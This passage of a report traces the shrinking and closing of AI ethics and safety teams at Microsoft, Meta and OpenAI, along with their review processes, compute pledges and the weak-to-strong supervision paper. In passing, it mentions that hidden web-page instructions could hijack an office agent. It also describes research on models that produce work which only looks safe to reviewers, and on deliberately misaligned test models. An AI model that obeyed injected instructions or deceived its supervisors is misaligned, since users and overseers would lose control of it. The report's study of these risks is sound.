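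The team's proposals included stopping users from putting living artists' names in prompts and setting up a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

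Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. But Microsoft did not identify them in its reply to Platformer, so outsiders cannot judge whether they addressed the copying of artists' styles or something easier to fix.

The memo also suggests that the team had little formal power. It argued for action largely by warning that complaints from artists and bad publicity would damage Microsoft's brand, and staff who could order a change would have less need to make that case. Events soon supported part of the warning. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images to train its system.

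### From about 30 people to none

In October 2022 Microsoft reorganised the team, cutting it to about seven people and moving most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer does not give the team's size just before the reorganisation, so it is unclear how many people moved in October and how many had left since 2020.

John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, met the team afterwards and explained the decision. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high". They wanted to get OpenAI's latest models, and the ones that followed, to customers "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move elsewhere.

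One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, speaking of the harm Microsoft's products had already done to society. He refused. "You don't have the view that I have," he said, adding that they could probably be thankful for that. He said of the team, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." He said more of the work would happen inside the product teams, and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

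The remaining members struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft told them to join a Teams call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery, where they learned that the company was eliminating the team.

Some reports treated these two steps as one. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, described the earlier transfers as part of the company's cutbacks and attributed the final closure largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott. Platformer's account supports treating the steps separately. Microsoft announced its plan to cut 10,000 jobs in January 2023, about three months after it had shrunk the team. Montgomery gave speed as the reason for the October decision, and most of the people involved stayed at Microsoft.

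The March closure was part of the general layoffs, in which Microsoft also cut other entire teams. Mackie names two that worked on virtual and mixed reality. Microsoft was cutting just under 5 percent of its workforce overall, so eliminating the whole ethics team was disproportionate, but so was eliminating those two. There is no comparable recording of managers explaining why they chose to cut the ethics team. The pressure Montgomery had described may still have applied, or managers may have seen seven people with a reduced role as an easy saving. In either case, the October decision had left the team more vulnerable to layoffs.

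Montgomery may have believed in October that the team would survive, then lost the argument when the company later looked for jobs to cut, so his assurance doesn't prove that he misled anyone. His description of where the work was going proved more accurate than his promise about the team.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft told Platformer that "over the past six years" it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and that its overall investment in this work was still rising despite the layoffs. A spokesperson told Meyer (2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*) that the growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective", and that the office had also grown in size and in the range of its work.

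Microsoft's reply is partly convincing. Platformer counted three groups at the company still working on AI risks, and a specialist who works beside the engineers every day may notice problems that a distant central team would miss. But the six-year comparison favours Microsoft because it starts when few people did this work, before the company set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, so almost any later number would count as growth. It also doesn't show how staffing changed between October 2022 and March 2023.

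Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that she had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found ethical principles embedded throughout the organisation. She believed the company had wanted to be on the right side, but thought that without an extra central team its efforts were "probably not long-term stable".

One employee told Platformer that nobody would now look at the user experience and design of AI products as a whole. Additional reviewers do not necessarily fill that gap, because a reviewer may check whether a finished chatbot gives dangerous answers without asking who might come to depend on it.

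### What the later staff numbers show

Microsoft began publishing annual reports on its responsible-AI work in 2024, and they can be used to check part of the company's reply. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) states that the number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft grew from 350 to over 400 in the second half of 2023, and that more than half of them did so full-time. The company also had over 140 Responsible AI Champions across its engineering and sales groups, more than 50 of whom had joined the programme that year.

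The increase is evidence that Microsoft continued its responsible-AI work after it closed the ethics and society team, but it doesn't show that the company replaced what it had cut, because the count starts after the closure. Testing the March 2023 claim would require a figure from before October 2022 that uses the same definition of who counts. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) also reported that the additional members included existing employees as well as new hires. An engineer who took on responsible-AI duties one day a week could therefore raise the total.

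The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, guessed in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time jobs. It compared this with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, which gave a share of at most 4 percent. Both figures are rough, and there is no agreed share that would be enough.

### What the reviews show

The newer reports describe procedures in more detail. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that each division has a corporate vice president who is accountable for following the company's AI policies. Below them, a division lead runs the process and works with senior Champions. This is the arrangement Montgomery outlined, in which the product groups do most of the work.

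Microsoft kept some central staff, including an AI Red Team that operates independently of the product teams. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service. This partly answers Bryson's concern, although a red team looks for ways to make a system fail and does not help designers decide what to build.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September 2026, gives the latest figures. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. The sensitive-use reviews make up almost a quarter of all such cases submitted since 2019.

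Employees start a review by answering a short set of factual questions about their product. Software then assigns it a level of risk and the requirements that follow, and Microsoft has added checks on the quality of these classifications. A product goes to the Sensitive Uses team if its use or foreseeable misuse could do any of the following:

- have serious consequences for someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for instance by deciding who gets priority for healthcare
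- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict human rights, as cameras in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble

Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers, went through such a review. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified several risks, including that hidden instructions in a web page could take control of the agent. The developers tested for these risks and made the agent ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. If Microsoft's account is accurate, specialists outside the product team influenced the design before most customers could use it, which is close to what the ethics and society team had tried to do.

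Microsoft has also resumed some of that team's other tasks. Policy, engineering and research staff now maintain guidance that turns the company's Responsible AI Standard into instructions for engineers. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched a programme to look for risks in new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember their users, before formal policy covers them. The programme began about two years after Microsoft laid off staff who specialised in anticipating risks, though the company did write requirements for generative AI in 2023.

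The number of reviews is a weak measure of how careful they are. Nearly 2,500 a year is about 48 a week, and the report's account of the process omits the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each case. Microsoft describes the same cases in one place as releases it "assessed" and in another as cases that teams submitted "to receive guidance", which the teams may be free to ignore.

The figures for reviews also leave out how many products the reviewers rejected or delayed. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications ban uses in restricted categories outright. For sensitive uses, however, its statistics cover the subjects of the cases but not their outcomes. The detailed examples all concern products that Microsoft released. They show that reviews can add safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what happens when a reviewer objects to a launch that a vice president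 wants.

The most senior body for such questions is the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly. One of its two leaders is Kevin Scott, whom Montgomery had named as a source of the pressure to move quickly. Scott has the authority to make engineers listen, but he is also responsible for getting AI products out and helps oversee the reviews that could slow them down. Nothing in Platformer's reporting suggests that the ethics and society team could have stopped a launch, so closing it probably removed a source of advice and criticism without changing who had the formal right to make decisions.

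Microsoft's later publications give some evidence of whether other staff took up one of the team's concerns, its warning about artists. In its 2024 report, Microsoft described meetings with news publishers and creative workers since early 2023, and new settings that let web publishers control how it uses their content. These measures address part of the memo's complaint about training data. By 2026 Bing Image Creator offered Microsoft's own model, MAI-Image-2, and the company described its safety testing in detail, including a manual review of more than 2,000 images. It listed explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the main risks, but did not mention the imitation of living artists, which the ethics and society team had asked it to prevent four years earlier.

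## Meta's Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams, 2022–2023

In September 2022, a month before Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team, Meta disbanded a similar group called Responsible Innovation. It split up another team, Responsible AI, in November 2023. Responsible Innovation helped designers work out how a new product might harm people or society, whether or not it used AI. Responsible AI studied the company's machine-learning systems, mainly to find out whether they treated groups of people fairly. Both teams began in 2018, when the company was still called Facebook.

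### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, founded the Responsible Innovation team. *Breadth & depth* (Stewart, 2021) compares the team to a general practitioner who looks at the whole patient early on and refers difficult problems to specialists. The team's members had backgrounds in subjects such as anthropology, civil rights and ethics. Product teams could drop in during office hours or book a "Foresight Workshop", where they might meet a philosopher, a film-maker and people from communities that the product could affect. Participants used a list of ten concerns, including privacy, safety and economic security, to discuss who might misuse the product and whom it might hurt by accident.

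Early in the pandemic, the Responsible Innovation team wrote guidance telling colleagues who were building COVID-19 products to consider whether profiteers could exploit a tool and whether a feature might seem insensitive. The team also advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Stewart wrote that the Responsible Innovation team gave advice and set standards, while other teams specialising in areas such as privacy and safety reviewed products before launch. Disbanding Responsible Innovation therefore removed a source of early criticism but left those reviews in place.

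The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had about 20 members. Fortune (2022) presented the closure as part of Meta's cost-cutting when its share price and profits were falling. The timing fits that explanation, but 20 salaries were a small saving for a company with tens of thousands of employees, so managers probably also thought they could do without the team.

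Meta said most of the team's members would do similar work elsewhere in the company but did not guarantee them jobs, according to *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, APH Networks' repost of a CNET report. Former members could still raise concerns in their new groups, but designers no longer had one central team to ask if they wanted a philosopher and a civil rights expert to look at an early sketch.

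### How Responsible AI came to focus on bias

The fullest account of the Responsible AI team's early years is Hao (2021), *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, published in MIT Technology Review. Hao interviewed the team's leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, over several months, as well as executives and current and former employees. Quiñonero Candela had earlier built machine-learning systems that Facebook used to target advertisements, and had helped spread the use of machine learning through the company. After the public learned in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked him to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society.

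The team began that April with five people and called itself the Society and AI Lab. Its members planned to write guidelines for product teams, and hoped eventually to have the authority to evaluate AI projects across the company and stop any that broke them. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the team's ideas made little progress.

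In August 2018 Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and its rivals of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, held his first meeting with Quiñonero Candela since the team's creation and asked him what he had learned about bias in AI. The team made bias its top priority and received more money and staff. In 2020 it merged with a group working on data privacy to form Responsible AI.

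Hao argued that Responsible AI's focus on bias suited the company because it might satisfy regulators without slowing growth. Reducing misinformation, she argued, would have meant promoting fewer of the posts that held people's attention. She reported that neither Responsible AI nor any other team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems in ways that might limit the spread of misinformation.

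Facebook rejected Hao's explanation. A spokesperson told her that it had set up the team because this was "the right thing to do". The company also said that no single team handled misinformation because each part of the platform had its own experts on how ranking affected it. But Schroepfer had told Hao that new and important problems needed a dedicated team, and that "the central team is still needed" even after product teams take on more of the work.

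Hao's evidence about the remit is strong. Facebook gave her what it called a full list of its other work on such problems, and Quiñonero Candela told her that changing the ranking systems was a job for other teams. Her evidence about the motive is weaker because it depends largely on timing and what former staff believed. Bias was also a real problem for Facebook. Almost none of its thousands of machine-learning models had been tested for it, and the US housing department later accused the company of using race to decide who saw housing advertisements.

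### How the team measured fairness

Isabel Kloumann, one of the team's founding members, had brought with her an early version of the tool that became Fairness Flow. According to Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), an engineer gives the tool a model's predictions, the correct answers, and the group to which each example belongs, such as an age range. The tool calculates how well the model works for each group. It can also compare the decisions of people who label posts for training with those of experts, since a model trained on biased labels will learn the bias.

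A difference between groups is not always unfair, so the team needed a way to tell when it was. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In one example, a platform decides that removing an innocent post is ten times as bad as leaving up a spam post. If the probability that a post is spam is *p*, removing it has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − *p*), and leaving it up has an expected harm of *p*. Removal is the better choice only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

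The software might in practice hold different groups to different standards. To check, the researchers use posts that score close to the removal cut-off to estimate what share of posts at the cut-off really are spam. Suppose the share is 91 percent for group A and 70 percent for group B. The software is then removing group B's posts on weaker evidence, as if a wrongful removal in that group were only about 2.3 times as bad as missed spam. If nobody chose that difference, engineers should look for its cause.

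Under this method, the software can remove a larger share of one group's posts than another's, because a group that posts more spam will lose more posts even if it is held to the same standard as everyone else.

According to the documentation for Fairness Flow, if conservatives posted more misinformation than liberals, a fair model should flag more of their posts, and vice versa. Hao reported that policy staff under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, instead took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told her that the policy staff had once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

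A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that there was a pattern of such interventions and declined to comment on the record about changes to misinformation models. Many of the incidents Hao described also took place before engineers adopted Fairness Flow. If the researcher's account is right, though, Kaplan's staff could stop a model, while the company's fairness specialists could only advise.

Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can show whether software carries out a policy evenly, but that people must still decide whether the policy is fair and whether the product should work that way at all. For example, a team could use it to confirm that Facebook removed bullying posts by the same standard for everyone without asking why the news feed promoted angry posts.

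Product teams did not have to use Fairness Flow, as Hao reported in March 2021 and Facebook confirmed later that month. Facebook added that it hoped to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually. Outside experts told VentureBeat that the tool was "completely insufficient". Facebook also listed fairness among the expectations that guided its Privacy Review, but that review had a different main purpose, and the listing did not give Responsible AI a veto.

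### Cuts and reorganisation before the break-up

Quiñonero Candela left the company in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved most of the teams closer to its products. Responsible AI moved to the Social Impact group, and Jerome Pesenti, who had led the central organisation, left. Meta (2022) explained that centralised work reaches its limits when "the last mile" is too far for product teams to cover. The reorganisation affected AI staff of every kind, so it is not evidence that Meta singled out Responsible AI. But it went against Schroepfer's earlier argument for a central team, and he was no longer chief technology officer.

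Meta's account of its responsible-AI work in 2022 covers new datasets, more user control over what they see, and efforts to prevent bias in advertising delivery. Meta had to do some of the advertising work whatever happened to the team, because it had agreed in a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw housing advertisements.

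Further cuts followed in 2023. Business Insider, quoted in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, reported that layoffs and a restructuring had left Responsible AI "a shell of a team". According to *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team*, Business Insider also reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before it could put its ideas into practice. This fits what Hao found two years earlier. The hope of a central team that could stop AI projects had failed well before Meta dissolved the unit.

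### The break-up of November 2023

In November 2023, The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the generative AI group, which Meta had set up that February to build products that produce text, images and other content. Others would move to AI infrastructure, the division that Verdict says is responsible for the systems and tools needed to develop and run AI products. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the moves, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023).

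Another spokesperson, Jon Carvill, said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reports that he also said the staff would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. Meta told Reuters that it wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of its main products.

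A reasonable argument supports Meta's explanation. A small central team cannot examine thousands of models, and Fairness Flow had depended on engineers choosing to use it. Specialists inside the generative AI group could influence a model while colleagues were still choosing its training data.

The explanation fits the team's older work less well. Much of that work had been on advertising, content moderation and the ranking of posts, but most of the team's members were now joining a group that worked on other products. The move brought them closer to Meta's newest products and probably further from the systems that served most of its users. Carvill promised continued support across the company, but he did not say who would take over Fairness Flow or the fairness assessments that Facebook had hoped to require. It is unclear how many of their earlier tasks the members kept after the move.

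### Safety work on the Llama models

About three weeks after the break-up became public, Meta released a set of safety tools for developers who used Llama, its family of freely downloadable language models. One of them, Llama Guard, is a model that checks whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer falls into a harmful category, such as planning a crime. Meta must have started work on it before November, so the tools are not evidence that the reorganisation succeeded. Llama Guard also does a different job from Fairness Flow, which measures whether a system works equally well for different people.

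At least one member of Responsible AI, Kloumann, contributed to Llama both before and after the team's break-up. She is a listed author on Meta's main papers on Llama 2, from July 2023, and Llama 3, from 2024. The long author lists do not show what each person did, so it is unclear whether she continued her work on fairness.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has no such visible connection. It covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons, and so belongs to AI safety. Meta says it will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the catastrophes the framework describes if it cannot reduce the risk. If the risk is lower, it says it will not release the model until it has made it safer. Senior managers make the decision. On paper this is a stronger power to stop a model than Responsible AI ever had, but it does not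 apply to a model that treats women worse than men.

### Automated risk reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of Meta's product risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a new feature before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex questions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

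Software can apply simple rules consistently and gives reviewers more time for hard cases. But a team filling in the questionnaire will not report a risk it has not noticed. Zvika Krieger, who directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation as it moved from manual to automated reviews, according to The New York Times.

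This was not the automation of Responsible Innovation's work. Stewart had written in 2021 that separate teams reviewed products before launch, and Meta had closed her team almost three years before NPR's report. But the two changes compound each other, because designers lost the people who had helped them foresee harms and then took on more responsibility for declaring those harms themselves.

### The arrangement in 2026

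Meta's later reorganisations make the former Responsible AI staff even harder to trace. In May 2025 it split its generative AI staff into two groups, one for AI products and one, called AGI Foundations, for the underlying technology, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Nobody lost a job at that point. That summer Meta reunited its AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

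In June 2026 Meta's labs hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and sold software to protect them. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the labs, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to Rob Fergus, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research.

The founders of Virtue AI lasted about four months at Meta. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that they and other members of the group had left. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", attributed this to different ways of working, and said the labs remained committed to safety, alignment and the study of severe risks. Without an account from the founders, it is impossible to tell whether the disagreement concerned safety. Meta had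 hired them from outside to work on the security of AI agents and advanced models, so their departure is separate from the closure of its two earlier teams. It is also unclear who in the labs now does that security work, and whether that person can delay a release.

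## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, studied how people could control future AI systems far more capable than themselves. The teams that Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta cut or merged before 2024 had dealt mostly with harms from existing products. OpenAI set a deadline for the Superalignment work and publicly pledged a share of its computing power to it, so outsiders can compare the company's later conduct with a specific promise.

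### The July 2023 brief

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, by which it meant AI much smarter than humans. It thought such AI could arrive before 2030. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. Leike said most of his existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

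OpenAI's main method of aligning its models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future system wrote a million lines of complicated code, reviewers could not check whether it was safe to run, and they might reward code that merely looked safe.

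The team's answer was to automate alignment research. It planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning stronger systems. That AI researcher would itself have to be trustworthy, so the team proposed three steps:

1. Train it with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate answers that people find hard to judge, and study how training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise.
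2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether the tests catch them.

OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety. It said it might fail.

OpenAI assigned the team only research. Other staff remained responsible for the safety of current models, including misuse and bias, and the announcement gave the team no authority over product decisions.

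### What 20 percent of the compute meant

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which AI companies get mainly from specialised chips called GPUs. Because the pledge said "to date", the amount was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and did not increase with later purchases.

If that secured stock is *C*, the pledge is 0.2*C* in total, or 0.05*C* a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly. Suppose *C* is 100 million hours of GPU time. OpenAI uses 25 million hours in the first year and then doubles its total use every year by buying more:

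| Year | OpenAI's total use (GPU hours) | Pledged to the problem (GPU hours) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 million | 5 million | 20% |
| 2 | 50 million | 5 million | 10% |
| 3 | 100 million | 5 million | 5% |
| 4 | 200 million | 5 million | 2.5% |

The company could therefore keep its promise in full while giving the problem a rapidly shrinking share of its resources. The pledge was still large by 2023 standards, and Leike commented that year that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

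Even the yearly amount was unclear. A source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate it. The pledge might have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. In the example above, the team's first-year allowance could be anything from 1 million to 20 million hours.

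About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. They said the team received far less than promised through the company's normal compute budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPU time between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

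The sources all said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That alone does not prove that the company broke its promise, because the team lasted only about ten months and, on an even schedule, would have received about 4 percent of that compute by then. OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for compute are stronger evidence, because if the company had set aside a reserve, it had little reason to turn down requests that would have fitted within it. The sources were anonymous, but Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

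Five senators wrote to Altman to ask what steps OpenAI was taking to honour its compute pledge or, if it was not honouring it, what percentage it was actually providing (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The company maintained that it had always intended the compute for safety work across OpenAI, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post the next day, according to NDTV.

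The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, because the company wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI had pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described its work on the safety of current models as additional. Kwon's letter referred to AI safety in general. Under that broader description, OpenAI could meet the target by counting the computing it uses to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, without devoting any more to superintelligence alignment. An outsider would need a breakdown of OpenAI's computing by project to check either version, and the company's reply on the pledge did not include one.

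### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its first paper in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied the supervision of superhuman AI before any existed, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The large model might learn to copy the small model's mistakes, or it might do better than its supervisor, which would be a hopeful sign for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

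The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on a task using correct answers, then measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the "ceiling", an estimate of the best the large model can do.

Burns and colleagues summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

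performance gap recovered = (large model's accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − small model's accuracy)

Suppose the task is to judge whether film reviews are positive. The small model gets 60 percent right, and the large model gets 90 percent right when trained on correct answers. When trained on the small model's labels, the large model gets 75 percent right. This recovers 15 of the 30 points between the first two scores, so the result is 0.5. A result of 0 would mean that the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 would mean that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

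A large model can outperform the small model that supervises it because its earlier training on huge amounts of text has already prepared it for many such tasks. The small model's labels only need to indicate which task to do, and its particular mistakes may be harder to learn than the task itself.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, with very different results:

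- On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when the two models were closer in size.
- On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

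The ChatGPT result matters most for alignment because RLHF depends on a model that makes this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further advances.

They also tried to improve on simple training, most successfully with a method that rewards the large model for making confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later repeated the experiment, explains the calculation. If the small model gives a film review a 30 percent chance of being positive and the large model gives it 80 percent, the method rounds the large model's estimate up to 100 percent and averages it with the small model's 30 percent. With equal weights, the new training target is 65 percent, which pushes the large model towards "positive" although the small model's label pointed the other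 way. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the method raised the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

In chess, the researchers got better results from a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, than from having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. For the ChatGPT task, they first trained the large model on the text of the conversations, without data on which answers people had preferred, and this raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. No method worked well on all three kinds of task, and Burns and colleagues did not recommend using any of them in practice yet.

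When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the large model learned its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but the researchers could identify the peak only by checking against the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

Burns and colleagues give two more reasons their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. The training data also contained human answers to questions much like those in the tests, but superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out of a model because it has never appeared in any text.

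The paper is good evidence that the team could do original research with the compute it had. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How the team came apart

In November 2023, before the team published its first paper, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to remove Altman and gave him the news. After employees rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

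Sutskever stayed on OpenAI's payroll for another six months, and some reports suggested he was leading the team remotely. Kahn's sources denied this, saying he never returned to work and had no access to the team's research. They also said he was the only team member with enough influence at the company to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had been a problem from the start.

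In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, accusing him of leaking information. He later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers for comment. He also said he had annoyed managers by sending board members a memo about weaknesses in the company's security. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising concerns.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike wrote on 17 May that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind".

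The same day, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a separate unit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). The company said this change had begun "weeks ago" (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). About 25 people remained on the team. Kahn reported that OpenAI told them only after Leike resigned that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

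Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". In a longer response, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn interpreted as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing those in development. That contrast is easy to overstate, since the team's main paper consisted almost entirely of experiments on OpenAI's own models.

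### Why OpenAI dissolved it

The loss of both leaders fits the timing of the team's breakup and Kahn's report of when the staff heard the news, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI ended the team as a separate unit. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, soon became head of alignment research and could have taken over the team as it stood.

OpenAI's statement that integration began weeks earlier also counts against this explanation. If it is accurate, the company was already breaking up the team before either leader announced he was leaving, and this may have helped bring Leike to his breaking point. But the statement also suited OpenAI, because it made the dissolution look planned rather than like a reaction to a public resignation. Nobody outside the company can confirm it without a dated internal message about the change.

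The explanation that fits more of the evidence is a common cause, that OpenAI's leaders valued the team's work less than the team did. Leike described a long disagreement over priorities, and OpenAI began refusing the team compute well before May. Leaders who held that view would be likely to give the team less compute, lose its leader and move its staff into other groups.

The common cause explains Leike's departure better than Sutskever's. Sutskever had stopped working with the team after the board crisis and did not criticise OpenAI when he left, so his exit probably had more to do with the failed attempt to remove Altman. Fast Company Middle East suggested that Leike's problems with Altman also went back to the crisis, because Leike had not signed the staff letter supporting Altman. That is weak evidence, since people have many reasons not to sign a letter.

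The Decoder raised another possibility, that OpenAI had overestimated the danger from AGI and its managers were cutting resources to match. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and long sceptical of such dangers, who suggested that people convinced of a "Great Evil" become more extreme until their organisation marginalises them. OpenAI's public statements don't show such a change of mind. In OpenAI (2024), a summary of its safety practices published four days after Leike's posts, the company still said it had to invest in aligning "far more capable systems". Its leaders may still have privately thought the problem less urgent than they had in 2023.

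The team probably declined because of the dispute over resources and priorities, and it ended that week because of the resignations. It remains unclear whether the new arrangement was worse. Safety experts told The Information that keeping the team apart from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude.

### Schulman and the new committee

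Before its dissolution, the Superalignment team had no power to veto a model's release. Under the rules OpenAI described that May, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations before release. The company's leaders made the final decision, and the board oversaw them.

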